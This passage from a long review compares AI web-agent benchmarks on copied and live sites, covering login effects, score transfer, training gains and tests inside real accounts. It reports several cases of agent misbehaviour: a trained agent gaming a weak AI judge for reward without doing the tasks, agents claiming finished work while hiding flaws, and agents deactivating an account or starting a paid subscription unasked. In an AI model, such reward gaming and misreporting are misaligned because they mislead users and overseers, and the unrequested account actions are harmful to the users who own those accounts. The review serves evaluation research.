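| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 17.3% (39 tasks) | 15.5% (35) | 1.8 | 4 |
| OpenWebRL-4B-SFT | 26.1% (59) | 21.2% (48) | 4.9 | 11 |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 20.4% (46) | 16.8% (38) | 3.6 | 8 |
| WebHarbor-4B | 28.8% (65) | 26.1% (59) | 2.7 | 6 |

Together, the models completed 209 tasks with automatic login and 180 without it, a drop of 29, or about 14%. They completed 11 fewer tasks on the store-management site and 11 fewer on the forum, but only two fewer in the shop. This makes sense, since anyone can look at a shop's products, while the management site can't be used without an account.

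The individual differences are less reliable. Without automatic login, WebHarbor-4B lost at least five tasks on the management site and six on the forum, but gained at least five on the other sites. At least 16 results therefore changed, so the net loss of six has a standard error of about $\sqrt{16} = 4$ tasks or more. Some of the gains were on the map, which has no user accounts, so logging in can't explain them. All four models lost tasks overall, so having to log in probably lowers scores somewhat, but the test can't show whether practice on login pages reduced this effect, since the difference between WebHarbor-4B and OpenWebRL-4B is only two tasks.

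Logging in here means typing a supplied password into a simple form. The test has no codes sent to a phone, no CAPTCHAs and no sessions that expire mid-task. The agent never has to ask the user for a password, choose between accounts or respond to a warning about an unfamiliar device. A frontier model could probably handle this form easily. GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of the tasks in WebHarbor's own test set, which was drawn from a collection where about a third of the tasks require a login. The omitted steps depend less on the model's ability. For example, an agent can't read a code on the user's phone unless somebody gives it access.

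### Which conditions matter most

The experiments used different tasks, agents and measures, so even the share of successes lost is only a rough way to compare them. The StressWeb figures are shares of checkpoints.

| Condition | Agent | Without it | With it | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network error on WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 42% | 2% | 95% |
| Dark theme | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% | 88% |
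| Unannounced double-clicks | Average of eight models | 53.9% | 26.2% | 51% |
| Server error on WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| Pop-ups | Average of eight models | 53.9% | 43.0% | 20% |
| Logging in with a supplied password | Four 4B models | 23.1% | 19.9% | 14% |
| Dark theme | Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 69% | 8% |

Most of the large losses come from conditions in which the agent has to notice that its usual approach has stopped working and try something else. Changes in appearance mainly hurt small agents that depend on screenshots. *AndroidReality* (2026), which tests agents on phones, gives partly similar results. Delayed or dropped actions did the least damage because the agents retried anyway. But changes to the font size, theme or screen orientation had the largest and most consistent effect, so appearance may matter more on a phone.

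An agent's design can matter as much as the condition being tested. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), visual disturbances reduced the success of Anthropic's computer-use agent by 6.6% and that of AppAgent, a phone agent, by 62.5%, both in relative terms.

There is little evidence that newer models handle every disturbance better. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 coped better with a dark theme than the small models did, but in StressWeb the newer GPT-5.2 kept 42% of its checkpoints when buttons needed a double-click and the agent wasn't told, compared with 55% for the older o4-mini. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Small changes that an agent could recover from made these models fail many tasks they completed on the unmodified sites. None of these experiments included the strongest current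 models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well recover better.

### Why the effects don't add up to a live score

The losses from separate real-world conditions can't simply be added together and subtracted from a sandbox score, because the sum counts some failures several times. A task that an agent fails when a pop-up appears may be the same one that it fails when a click doesn't work. In StressWeb, the models averaged 53.9% before these conditions were added. The average losses for disguised code, moved elements, failed actions, pop-ups and unannounced double-clicks add up to 58.4 points, so subtracting them all would predict a score below zero.

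Multiplying the shares that remain avoids an impossible answer. If each condition acted independently, the models would keep about 26% of their checkpoints and score around 14%. But there is no good reason to expect the conditions to be independent. The same weak agent may fail under all of them, which would make the combined loss smaller, or the loss could be larger, for example if the button that closes a pop-up doesn't respond. Ullrich and colleagues and Bai and colleagues mostly tested one change at a time, so their main results can't show how the losses combine.

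The other problem is that these experiments measure the effect of a condition when it is present, not how often users encounter it. If a share $q$ of real tasks includes the condition, it adds about $q\Delta_c$ to the average loss. A network error lowered the WebVoyager agent's score by 40 points, but if only one task in 50 met such an error, the average loss would be 0.8 points. A login form that lowered the score by 3 points on every task would matter more. Calculating the total loss for a particular person requires knowing how common each condition is on the sites they use, and these experiments leave out some important conditions, such as sites actively blocking automated visitors.

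Step limits can also cause two conditions together to produce a failure that neither causes alone. Suppose a task takes an agent 40 steps and the limit is 50. Logging in adds six steps, and dealing with pop-ups adds another six. The agent finishes in time with either one, but runs out of steps with both.

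## Comparisons of the same agents on copied and live websites

Comparing the same agents' scores on a copied site and on the live one measures transfer more directly. Two teams have copied the 15 popular sites in WebVoyager and compared agents' scores on the copies with published scores from the live sites. Agents did better on one team's copies than on the live sites, but much worse on the other team's. Only one of WebVoyager's 643 tasks asks the agent to sign in, so both comparisons measure almost entirely the effect of the site, not of signing in.

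### How volunteers built WebHarbor's copies

The larger collection, *WebHarbor*, has 153 sites, which 57 volunteers built with coding agents over about five months. The sites cover WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, a live benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 sites.

The instructions for the coding agents describe five stages:

1. Explore the live site in a browser, record its pages, links and forms, and build a version with its own database. The pictures come from the original site or from similar public sources.
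2. Write 15 to 20 tasks, reusing suitable WebVoyager tasks word for word.
3. Attempt every task in a browser and add any page, record or function that is missing.
4. Remove shortcuts, such as an answer that is visible in the search results, and add at least five near misses for each task. A near miss is an item that fails exactly one requirement, for example a coat in the right size and style but the wrong colour.
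5. Fix the starting contents of the database and check that a reset restores every byte.

Human reviewers then compared each copy with the original and worked through its tasks, in two or three rounds of one to two hours per site. Human review was needed because, in an earlier pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing.

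The reviewers also wrote a verifier for each task. It compares the database before and after the run and rejects changes to unrelated records. An agent that booked the right room but also deleted a saved address would fail, whereas OSWorld's verifiers usually miss that kind of damage.

These checks are good evidence that a copy looks right and that its tasks are possible, but they don't measure whether the tasks are as hard as they would be on the live site. The instructions ask for roughly 50 to 200 main items per site, such as products or hotels, far fewer than on Amazon or Booking.com. Static substitutes replace some interactive maps and live prices. A small catalogue makes the right item easier to find, but the items that nearly match make it easier to choose the wrong one, so it's hard to predict whether a copy will be easier or harder than the original.

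### Higher scores on the copies, in the same order

The WebHarbor team compared four agents on live WebVoyager and on its copies of the same sites:

| Agent | Live | Copies | Difference (points) | Rank in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 | 4 |

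All four scored higher on the copies, by an average of 10.9 points. The order is the same, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1. The team also reports a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. If $x_i$ is an agent's live score, $y_i$ is its score on the copies, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{166.9}{\sqrt{291.1 \times 148.7}} \approx 0.80$$

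GPT-5.1 is the main reason this isn't closer to 1. It scores well below average on the live websites but slightly above average on the copies.

The differences vary too much for a simple correction. For example, subtracting the other three agents' average difference of 8.2 points from GPT-5.1's 74.7% on the copies would predict a live score of 66.5%, which is more than 10 points too high.

The matching order is also weaker evidence than a correlation of 1 suggests. There are 24 ways to rank four agents, so two unrelated tests would produce the same order one time in 24. If we assume that Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller version of Qwen3-VL-235B, would come last on any test, only three agents are left to rank, and the chance rises to one in six.

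Those three agents' scores span 18.2 points on the live sites but only 3.8 on the copies. Qwen3-VL-235B beat GPT-5.1 by 1.7 points on the copies. With 600 tasks, the difference between two scores of about 75% has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so a second run could easily reverse their order. The rank correlation would then be 0.8.

### Whether the two tests were the same

The comparison covers the same sites, but WebHarbor doesn't say that it uses the same tasks, and the task counts suggest that it doesn't. The 2,288 training tasks are 80% of those on 123 sites, so these sites have about 2,860 tasks. That leaves about 660 of WebHarbor's 3,518 tasks for the other 30 sites, which include all 15 from WebVoyager. Unless the remaining 15 sites have hardly any tasks, the copies of WebVoyager's sites have fewer than the original 643.

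Many of the tasks in the comparison are probably WebVoyager's or very similar. Qwen3-VL-4B completed 62.8% of the comparison tasks, but the same base model completed 19.7% of WebHarbor's own 306-task test set, which includes more logged-in and write tasks. The matching order of the agents on copied and live sites is therefore evidence about simple look-ups on 15 sites, and it provides little evidence about the third of WebHarbor's tasks that require an account.

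At least some of the live scores seem to come from earlier papers. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a project that trains small agents on live websites, reports identical live scores for the two Qwen models. For Orchard-4B, the WebHarbor team cites *Orchard* (2026), which describes a framework for training agents. If the team reused published results, the live and copied tests probably took place months apart and may have used different harnesses and judges.

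On WebHarbor's test set, GPT-5.5 completed 26.9% of the tasks with a basic browser harness and 79.7% with OpenCode, which gave it coding tools as well as the browser. This 52.8-point difference is almost five times the average difference between results on the live sites and on the copies.

The WebHarbor team says agents score higher on the copies because the copies have no outdated content or blocking. The effect could be large. If 22% of live tasks were out of date, an agent that failed all of those and completed 76.4% of the rest would score only about 60%.

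However, Yang and colleagues had already removed much of this problem. They used a set of 595 tasks after the developers of Microsoft's Fara-7B agent had removed impossible tasks and updated old ones. They also used a commercial browser service that solves CAPTCHAs. Outdated tasks therefore probably explain little of the 10-point differences for the two Qwen models. Blocking may explain more, since access or technical problems caused 51 of the 100 failures that Yang and colleagues examined for their own agent. Easier tasks or a more lenient verifier on the copies could also produce differences of this size.

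### Live WebVoyager scores have errors of their own

It is natural to treat the live score as the truth and ask how far the copy departs from it. But WebVoyager is no longer a single test. Besides Yang and colleagues, *Surfer 2*, *RMSWeb* (2026) and *Back to Basics* (2026), which all test web agents, use different subsets of the original tasks:

| Source | Tasks | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original WebVoyager | 643 | None |
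| Yang and colleagues | 595 | Impossible tasks removed and old ones updated |
| *Surfer 2* | 590 | Google tasks moved to Bing; majority vote of three judgements by GPT-4o |
| *RMSWeb* | 588 | 55 outdated or uncheckable tasks removed |
| *Back to Basics* | 536 | 107 blocked or outdated tasks removed |

These choices can change a score substantially. In *Back to Basics*, one agent completed 60.3% of 643 tasks, but 69.2% of the 536 left after the researchers removed those they had classified as blocked or outdated. The 8.9-point rise is almost as large as the average difference between WebHarbor's copies and the live sites. The judge had accepted the agent's answers on 17 of the 107 removed tasks, so either some of those tasks were still possible or the judge accepted answers it should have rejected. On Online-Mind2Web, removing 20 blocked tasks raised the same agent's score by only 0.4 points.

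Scores also depend on the page format a model receives and the number of steps it may take. In the results that Yang and colleagues collected, GPT-5 scores 70.6% on WebVoyager with a text version of each page and 30 steps, and 90.6% with numbered screenshots and 100 steps. Gemini 3 Flash uses the text version in both of its tests and scores 74.4% with 30 steps and 85.6% with 100. These differences are in addition to the effects of location and time that Emergence WebVoyager lists.

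Live tasks are also harder to score. According to *WebForge*, 22.3% of WebVoyager's tasks have no single fixed answer, so evaluators usually use a language model to judge the result. *WebForge* cites BrowserArena, another test on live sites, in which GPT-4o's judgments of agents' work matched people's only 68% of the time.

Results from WebHarbor's test set give an idea of how much the scoring method matters. The team scored agents' runs both with programmed verifiers and with an AI judge that could inspect the screenshots and the database:

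| Agent, basic browser harness | Programmed verifier | AI judge | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | 95.4% | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% | 27.4% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4% | 37.9% | 11.5 |
| WebHarbor-4B | 30.0% | 41.5% | 11.5 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 score almost the same under the verifier but more than 10 points apart under the judge. A comparison that used a programmed verifier on a copy and an AI judge on the live site could therefore show a large difference even if the agents behaved identically on both sites. It could also rank two agents differently on each site.

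### Copies on which agents did worse

*Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a paper about training a small desktop and browser agent, introduces WebVoyager-Static, an offline version of all 643 WebVoyager tasks. Five models scored 12.8 to 33.1 points lower on it than their published live scores. This is the opposite of WebHarbor's result, although both teams copied the same sites.

The table gives four examples, using the live scores that Yang and colleagues list:

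| Agent | Live | WebVoyager-Static | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% | 46.8% | -31.4 |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 74.1% | 47.1% | -27.0 |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 40.4% | -33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 61.3% | 53.7% | -7.6 |

The order also changes. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the only one of the four that isn't a specialised web agent, goes from last to first. The rank correlation for these four is -0.4, compared with 1 for WebHarbor's four. Neither figure is reliable with so few agents, but together they show how much the result can depend on the choice of agents and copy.

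*Mage-VL-Cowork* attributes the lower scores to stricter checking. WebVoyager-Static checks which pages the agent visited, whether the result meets the user's requirements and what the site's database contains. It can catch an agent that reports a booking it never submitted, which an AI judge might miss. This explanation is plausible, but most WebVoyager tasks involve finding information, so bookings never submitted and baskets left empty probably account for only part of the 27-point drop. The checks on visited pages and user requirements may account for more of it.

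If the explanation is right, many of the published live scores are too high, and WebVoyager-Static could be a better measure of what agents can do on the live sites. The copied sites might also be harder to use than the originals, or lack pages that the specialised agents rely on. Separating these explanations would require applying the same checks to live runs. Ideally, a comparison would use the same tasks, harness and judge for both versions, and run them within a few days of each other. Neither of these two comparisons meets those conditions.

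### Similar rankings on different benchmarks

*WebForge* uses a looser comparison, because its websites aren't copies of particular live ones. AI agents create a small site for each task, using real sites as models for the layout and as sources of pictures and product data. They also add pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. Another agent then checks that it can complete the task in a browser within 50 actions. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed.

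The ranking of the models is part of the case for transfer. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 75.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 69.9%, Gemini 3 Flash with 67.1% and GPT-5.2 with 59.5%. *WebForge* notes that the Browser Use Benchmark, a set of 100 hard tasks from four other benchmarks, also ranks Gemini 3 Pro above Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 third.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are different models, so the quoted rankings have only Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in common. Two unrelated tests would rank one pair the same way half the time by chance. *WebForge* calls this ranking evidence of transfer but says a formal correlation study is beyond its scope. It acknowledges that its sites have no real servers and contain tens to hundreds of products, while a real shop might have millions.

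Even two live benchmarks can rank agents differently. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), by Xue, Qi and colleagues, introduced Online-Mind2Web partly because scores on narrower benchmarks seemed too high. According to *WebForge*, an agent called Browser Use reportedly scored about 90% on WebVoyager but only 30% on Online-Mind2Web, where people checked the results. The discrepancy remains, although the agents of that time are long out of date.

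*HyWe* (2026), which tests agents that can both search the web and operate websites, lists more recent results. GPT-5.5 scores lower than the older GPT-5 on WebVoyager (85.1% compared with 90.6%) but higher on Online-Mind2Web (74.7% compared with 57.7%).

WebHarbor lists scores for 14 models on both live benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.47. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in harnesses and step limits, and some from the tasks. Online-Mind2Web tasks usually take more steps and cover about nine times as many sites. A perfect copy of WebVoyager would reproduce its ranking, but that ranking would still be a poor guide to performance on Online-Mind2Web, let alone on the sites a particular user visits.

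### Training an agent in copies

WebHarbor also tested whether training an agent on copied sites improves its performance on live ones. It compared WebHarbor-4B with OpenWebRL-4B, both of which it also evaluated on its login test.

Their shared starting model had learned from 412 demonstrations by a much larger model. Yang and colleagues then had OpenWebRL-4B practise on about 2,200 live tasks, while WebHarbor-4B practised on 2,288 tasks in 123 copies. The training method and the harness were the same, but the step limits and the length of training differed somewhat. The last column in this table shows results on WebHarbor's own test set, according to the programmed verifier:

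| Model | WebVoyager, live | Online-Mind2Web, live | WebHarbor, copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 19.7% |
| After demonstrations | 60.2% | 47.0% | 29.1% |
| After practice on live sites (OpenWebRL-4B) | 74.1% | 67.0% | 19.7% |
| After practice on copies (WebHarbor-4B) | 81.2% | 70.4% | 30.0% |

After the demonstrations, practice on copied sites added 21.0 points on WebVoyager and 23.4 on Online-Mind2Web. The training included none of the 15 WebVoyager sites, so the model seems to have learned skills that work on unfamiliar sites. But all 123 training copies imitate sites from Online-Mind2Web, though with different tasks, so the model had practised on imitations of many of that benchmark's live sites. Its gain there was only slightly larger, which suggests that it mostly learned general skills rather than the layouts of particular sites.

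The size of these gains is uncertain because the team left out invalid runs, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA. Only 139 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks produced valid runs for all three trained models, and 128 of those were searches for information. On those 128 tasks, WebHarbor-4B scored 15.1 points higher than the model trained only on demonstrations. This gap is still large, and it is a fairer comparison than the 23.4 points in the table because both models attempted the same working tasks.

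There is much less evidence that practising on copies is better than practising on live sites. Yang and colleagues, who reported OpenWebRL-4B's scores, counted blocked runs as failures, although their browser service prevented some of the blocking. If WebHarbor-4B's WebVoyager score left out 9% of runs, counting them as failures would reduce it from 81.2% to about 74%, the same as OpenWebRL-4B's. On Online-Mind2Web, leaving out 5% would be enough to explain the difference. The WebVoyager judges also differed, with GPT-4.1 used for WebHarbor-4B and GPT-4o for OpenWebRL-4B.

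Small changes to training can shift WebVoyager scores by about as much as WebHarbor's 7.1-point lead. When Yang and colleagues changed only the step limit during training, their model's score fell from 74.1% to as low as 66.7%. With a different AI judge during training, it was 68.9%. The WebHarbor team trained only one model, so its lead could partly reflect a lucky choice of settings.

Copies would still be useful for training even if they were only as good as live sites, because each WebHarbor site resets in about seven seconds and doesn't block the agent.

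### Why a copy can teach well but measure badly

A copy doesn't need to predict an agent's live success rate to be useful for training. In the method that both teams used, the agent makes five attempts at each task. An AI judge gives a successful attempt a reward of 1 and a failed one a reward of 0, with an extra penalty if the agent repeatedly produces commands that the software can't read. The training program then compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward for the five attempts and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

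$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the agent would succeed in two out of five attempts on the live site, but in four out of five on an easier copy:

| Site | Success rate | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 40% | 1.22 | -0.82 |
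| Copy | 80% | 0.50 | -2.00 |

The agent's success rate is twice as high on the copy as on the live site, so it would be a bad predictor of live performance. But training on either site encourages successful attempts and discourages failed ones, so the agent can learn the same kind of behaviour from either if it succeeds on both. The agent learns nothing from a task only when the copy is so easy or so hard that all five attempts have the same result, and the training program discards such groups.

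Errors by the judge can do more harm during training because they may reward the wrong behaviour. Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general-purpose model, as the judge during training. The agent learned to earn high rewards from the judge without completing the tasks, so its rewards rose above those in the main experiment while its success rate on live tasks was much lower.

In WebHarbor's own results, the test set greatly understated how much the model gained on live sites from practice on copies. The model's live scores rose by more than 20 points, but its score on WebHarbor's test set rose by only 0.9 points, or about three tasks out of 306. When scored by the AI judge, the test-set gain was 6 points.

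After practice on live sites, OpenWebRL-4B scored 14 to 20 points higher than the model it started from on the two live benchmarks, but 9.4 points lower on the copied sites in WebHarbor's test set. It also scored lower on WebArena. Part of the reason may be that WebHarbor and WebArena have more tasks that involve logging in and changing records, while most tasks on the live benchmarks involve finding information. A user who chose between these two models by their WebHarbor test scores would pick the worse one for looking things up on live sites.

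## Tests on live sites with logged-in accounts

The comparisons of copied and live sites involve almost no logging in, so they can't show how well agents work inside a user's account. A few studies come closer to testing this. In WebSP-Eval, by Ramesh and colleagues, agents change privacy and security settings, mostly in test accounts. In ClawBench, by Zhang and colleagues, agents order, book and apply for things as an invented person. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of document editing in Microsoft's Office web apps. *Web Bench*, built by the companies Skyvern and Halluminate, has the largest set of tasks. Skyvern also develops a browser agent.

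| Study | Live sites | Account | Real user's data? | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSP-Eval | 28 | Test accounts; the test software logs in | No, random profile details | Banks; sites with a second login step or identity checks |
| ClawBench | 144 | None at the start; the agent registers where needed | No, one invented person | Compulsory phone codes and ID checks; paid subscriptions; open-ended settings changes |
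| Office test, Artificial Analysis | Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web | A OneDrive folder | No, files come with the task | Everything except document editing |
| Web Bench | 452 | Some tasks include logging in | Not stated | Sites behind paywalls or without an English version |

WebSP-Eval, ClawBench and the Office test can help measure the effect of a live site, but not of a real user's data.

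### Preparing accounts and preventing damage

WebSP-Eval has 200 task instances, such as making a profile private, turning off marketing emails or ending old login sessions. Ramesh and colleagues created a Google account for an invented person and used it to register on the other sites, with random names, ages and interests. They added empty items where tasks needed them, such as a code repository to make private. Their software logs in before the agent starts.

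It also puts the relevant setting into a known position, in three steps:

1. A researcher changes the setting once by hand while a browser extension records each click. For every button or switch, the extension saves several descriptions, including its label, its identifier in the page's code and its place on the page.
2. Before each run, a script repeats the clicks. If one description no longer matches anything on the page, the script moves on to the next.
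3. At the switch itself, the script reads whether it is on or off, clicks only if the position is wrong, and checks the result.

One recording is therefore enough for both starting positions. The method restores much less than a sandbox reset, because anything on the server that the script doesn't touch stays as the last agent left it. Recordings can also go out of date, as when Steam, a games shop, renamed part of its preferences page during the experiments. Making a new recording takes about two minutes.

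Amazon-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for shopping agents, also has some tasks that need an account. It covers only Amazon. Ramesh and colleagues say it has no way to restore the account between runs, so one agent's changes can carry over to the next.

ClawBench instead avoids leftovers from earlier runs by starting each run with an empty browser and a new email address. The agent receives files containing the address, date of birth, CV and financial details of an invented person called Alex Green, and it opens an account wherever a site requires one. A user's own browser would often be logged in already, with an address and a card on file. ClawBench's tasks are therefore closer to those of a new customer than an existing one, which may make them harder.

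ClawBench's test software includes an interceptor that blocks the final request in each task. For each task, Zhang and colleagues specify the web address that receives this request, the method (such as POST, which sends data to a server) and the fields it must contain. When a request matches, the interceptor blocks it and ends the run.

In one task, the agent must order a single Pad Thai on Uber Eats, delivered to Alex's home, with the note "no peanuts". According to Zhang and colleagues, a language model judges the run by comparing its recording with the human one and checking the quantity, the address, the note and whether the agent reached the last step of the checkout. The interceptor has nothing to match in this task because Zhang and colleagues enter a placeholder wherever the agent would need a valid payment card. Alex's card is fake, so the payment should fail anyway.

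The judge passes an agent that does everything correctly until either the interceptor stops it or the site asks for a phone code, so a pass doesn't mean that the site accepted the order. An agent that can't get past a CAPTCHA fails.

### Agents inside an open account

In December 2026, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% on the Office test's 52 tasks. The files were in a real OneDrive folder, Microsoft's online storage service. The agents saw only screenshots and worked with clicks and keystrokes. They couldn't read a spreadsheet from the page's code, because Office draws much of its interface as a picture. A program then checked the saved files item by item.

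The 98% includes partial credit, but the share of tasks completed in full must also be high, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% on 50 of the tasks and lost points only on the other two, which involve following a drawn line. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but none was both fair and able to separate the best models by how well they use a browser.

This is good evidence that working on files in a live online account isn't an obstacle in itself, since the best agents can reliably edit and save the files once they are open. The test is much weaker evidence about getting into an account, because the score depends only on the saved files. The tasks are also narrow. All the apps come from one company, and each task supplies a short brief and the files to work on. The agent doesn't have to search through years of documents, pay anyone or respond to an unexpected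 message.

An agent may not need a browser for this kind of work. When Artificial Analysis gave the top models the same files and let them run code instead of using a browser, the models scored 2 to 3 points higher at a third to half of the cost. Users who can share their files directly might do better with this approach, but it won't help on sites that offer only web pages.

Even the strongest agents are poor at noticing their own mistakes. Across all the models tested, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. Most of the lost points came from misreading the screen, such as taking a wrong value from a chart or table.

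The models in WebSP-Eval are about a year older, and their results vary more. Ramesh and colleagues gave each model the 200 tasks twice, once with directions to the right settings page and once without:

| Model | With directions | Without directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 61.0% |
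| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.0% | 20.0% |

Directions helped most models, which suggests that finding a setting is part of the difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception and did slightly better without directions.

Some of the failures come from limiting each run to ten minutes and 20 actions, not counting scrolling and waiting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a limit on about a quarter of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74 tasks in early tests with a three-minute limit and 118 with ten minutes. A user who doesn't mind waiting would get better results than the three-minute limit suggests.

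The scoring is fairly accurate by the standards of live tests. Three models judge each run, and their majority verdict matched human labels on 95.5% of a sample of 200 runs. Ramesh and colleagues later reviewed 315 failures and discarded 27, or about 9%, because the agent had succeeded. The true success rates without directions are therefore probably a little higher than those in the table, unless the models also passed a similar number of failed runs.

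WebSP-Eval's 200 tasks have no sandboxed version, so nobody can use them to calculate the gap between sandboxed and live scores. WebSP-Eval does show that an agent from late 2025 could complete most routine settings tasks on live sites once somebody had logged it in.

### When a setting is already correct

On-off switches, which appear in 98 of the 200 instances, caused a large share of the failures. A language model that read the judge's explanations attributed failure to a switch in 49 of those 98 instances for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 49 for GPT-5.1, and 18 for Gemini 3 Pro. This method is rough, since it attributed none of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures to page elements, even though that model made 25 outright mistakes.

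A better test uses the 62 tasks that Ramesh and colleagues ran from both starting positions. Most of these tasks involve turning something off. If the setting is already off, the agent should check it and leave it alone. An agent that always clicks the switch would succeed when the setting starts on but undo the user's choice when it starts off.

| Model | Succeeded from both | Only when it started on | Only when it started off | Failed from both |
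|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 19 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 17 | 9 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 25 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 41 of the 62 tasks (66%) when the settings started on, but only 30 (48%) when they started off. Its success rate for a particular user would therefore depend on that user's current settings. If a share $h$ of the settings start on, the expected rate is

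$$S = hS_{\text{on}} + (1-h)S_{\text{off}}$$

For a user who has already turned off three-quarters of these settings, this gives a success rate of $0.25 \times 66\% + 0.75 \times 48\%$, or about 53%. A careful user would get worse results than a careless one, and each mistake could expose something the careful user had chosen to hide. Testers can't detect this problem in a sandbox that restores the same starting position before every run, even if it copies the site accurately. Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same success rate from both positions, so newer models may have largely overcome the problem.

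Other failures involved small details of a site's design. On Steam, Gemini 3 Pro turned off the right two options but never scrolled down to the "Save Changes" button, so the site kept the old settings. On Duolingo, a language-learning site, Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to make a profile private but instead completed a beginner's French lesson. Ramesh and colleagues reviewed failures by hand and found 76 in which the agent misread a setting's position and then wrongly concluded that it had succeeded.

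When asked to sign out of Pinterest, Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated the account, a mistake that would have been more serious in a real account. Gemma 3 27B went through the steps leading up to payment for a subscription to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Ramesh and colleagues saw potentially destructive actions only occasionally, and they don't report a rate. But a user might care more about one such action than about several tasks the agent failed to finish.

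Agents were also inconsistent. Ramesh and colleagues repeated some of the tasks without directions so that each had three attempts. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts, its chance of having succeeded at least once, or every time, in $k$ attempts drawn from those $n$ is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

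A task completed in two of three attempts scores 1 on pass@3 and 0 on pass³. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro by this stage, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed 90% of its 98 tasks at least once but only 51% every time.

These tasks are harder than the full set, because for each model the researchers chose every task it had failed the first time but only a sample of those it had completed. The completed tasks tell us more about consistency. The published figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated 51 tasks it had completed at the first attempt and completed only about 28 of them on both further attempts, so a single run can make an agent look more reliable than it is.

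### Read tasks and write tasks

Web Bench has 5,750 tasks, which Skyvern and Halluminate divide into read tasks and write tasks. The write tasks include filling in forms, logging in, entering two-factor codes and downloading files. Every agent did much worse on the write tasks. Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did best on the read tasks, and Skyvern's own agent did best on the write tasks.

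Agents that failed read tasks often got lost on the site or extracted the wrong information. Those that failed write tasks often declared success too early or couldn't find the right part of the page to click. Sometimes an agent clicked "Submit" and assumed it had finished, when the site had responded with a CAPTCHA.

The direction of the result is plausible, and people checked every outcome. But Skyvern has a commercial interest in the test, its own product won on the harder half, and it ran several of the competing models on its own browser service. Some failures came from blocked pages and rejected logins rather than agent errors, so the gap doesn't measure only how hard it is to change something on a site. The models are also long out of date.

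ClawBench consists almost entirely of write tasks. In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks, Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1%, GLM-5 completed 24.2%, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. No task was completed by all eight models, and 68 were completed by none.

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures in detail. Some had more than one cause:

| Cause | Runs | Would it affect a user who is already logged in? |
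|---|---|---|
| Blocked by bot detection | 8 | Possibly less often |
| Stopped before the final step | 7 | Yes |
| Stuck while logging in or registering | 5 | Rarely, unless the session expires |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 | Yes |
| Repeated the same actions without progress | 3 | Yes |
| Made up information for a form | 2 | Less often, if the site has the details on file |

The last column is inferred from the causes, since the agents never worked in an established account. It suggests that ClawBench could underestimate how well the same agent would do in a user's own browser, but the sample is too small to estimate by how much.

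Blocking can also lead an agent to do something the user didn't ask for. In one task, GLM-5 had to apply for a flat through Zillow, an American property site. After failing a check that required it to press and hold a button, it began searching on a different rental site, but it never applied for a flat on either one.

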